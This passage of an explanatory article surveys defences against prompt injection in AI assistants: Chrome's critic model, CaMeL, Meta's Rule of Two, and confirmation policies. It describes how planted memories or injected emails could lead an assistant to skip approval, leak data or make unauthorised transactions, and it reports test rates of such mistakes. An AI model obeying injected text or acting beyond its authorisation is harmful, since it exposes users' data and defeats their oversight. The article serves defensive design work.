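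Google has built a related idea into Chrome. In December 2025 its Chrome security team described protections for the browser's Gemini assistant in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the assistant proposes and can reject it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Google names both the two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

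Chrome's version is weaker than CaMeL because the model that plans the actions still reads web pages, and the critic is a language model that can make mistakes. The design does let the assistant change its plan when a page is not as expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced that their main chatbots use CaMeL's full design.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a simpler rule for developers who cannot rebuild their assistants, in *Agents Rule of Two*. It lists three properties:

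- A: the assistant processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an assistant should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change data or communicate externally. An assistant with all three needs a person to supervise it or some other reliable check to approve its actions. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns only the theft of data, to harmful actions such as deleting files.

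Applied strictly, the rule would stop Nora's chatbot from using email, memory and web access freely in the same conversation.

| What Nora asks for | A | B | C | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of today's email, with web access and memory on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| The same summary, with web access, sending and memory off | Yes | Yes | No | May run alone |
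| Research on deposit rules, with no apps or memory | Yes | No | Yes | May run alone |
| Sending her own leases to addresses she types, with no outside text | No | Yes | Yes | May run alone |

Switching off the web is not enough for the summary in the second row, because saving a memory also changes something. A chatbot that reads email and can write memories therefore has all three properties, even if it cannot contact anyone.

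Memory can also defeat a rule that applies to one session at a time, because a planted memory brings a stranger's text into a later conversation that appears to have only properties B and C. The developer would have to treat any memory that might have come from outside as untrusted input, and a chatbot with a long memory could then have untrusted input in nearly every conversation.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can be enough to do harm. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' text and can change things could publish a false notice on Nora's website without seeing any private data. The rule is therefore most useful as a quick way to spot dangerous combinations. CaMeL can allow all three properties at once because it tracks which data reaches which action, but it takes far more work to build.

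### Asking the user to confirm

CaMeL, Chrome and the Rule of Two all rely on the user when the software cannot determine what to do. OpenAI does too, under a policy that specifies when its models should stop and get approval, for instance before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI measured the policy's effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

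| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol: with policy | GPT-6 Astra: no policy | GPT-6 Astra: with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference for the older model but little for Astra, which was already more careful, and it did not reduce Astra's leaks. The tests measured the models' own mistakes in confusing situations, so the policy might do better or worse against an injected email. The policy also relies on the model to recognise that an action needs approval, and an injection might lead the model to judge that none is needed. A check in ordinary software, such as CaMeL's, would request approval regardless of the model's judgement.

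Repeated requests for approval weaken the protection because almost all of them are harmless, so users learn to approve them without reading. If Nora's chatbot asks her 20 times a day, she will see about 5,000 requests in a working year, of which perhaps one comes from an attacker. If by then she reads only one request in ten, the attack has a 90% chance of getting through.

Careful reading may not be enough either if a request is as vague as "Allow access to Gmail?", whereas Nora can check "Send damp_survey.pdf to Bob?" A useful request names the recipient and the exact content, and shows whether either came from a stranger's text. Labels can also reduce the number of requests. If they show that Bob can already open the survey, the chatbot doesn't need to ask Nora before sending it, so she is more likely to notice when it asks about the passports.

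### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the flaw may never be fully removed, because a language model, unlike a database, has no internal boundary between commands and data. The NCSC advised developers to design systems that limit the damage.

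Debenedetti and colleagues, by contrast, claim provable security. Their claim is compatible with the position of OpenAI and the NCSC that nobody can promise a model will never follow a stranger's instruction. CaMeL's reading model can be fooled as easily as any other, and the guarantee covers only what the rest of the system then does. In effect, CaMeL supplies the boundary that the NCSC finds missing, but does so outside the model, where the NCSC also advises developers to put their protections.

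People can more reasonably disagree about how much of a chatbot's work such a guarantee can cover. It suits requests whose steps are clear from the user's own words, such as sending Bob a file, but not requests in which a stranger's text is supposed to decide what happens next, which are part of the reason people want assistants. The OSWorld result suggests that the loss grows as tasks become more open-ended, though better planning models may reduce it.

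Whether better training is enough depends on what the chatbot can do. An attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts may be low enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes. It is harder to accept in one that can read a company's mail and send files, because an attacker who fails with one employee can write to the next with little effort. The developer of that chatbot would want a limit that still holds when an injection succeeds, and would have to give up some open-ended requests to get it.
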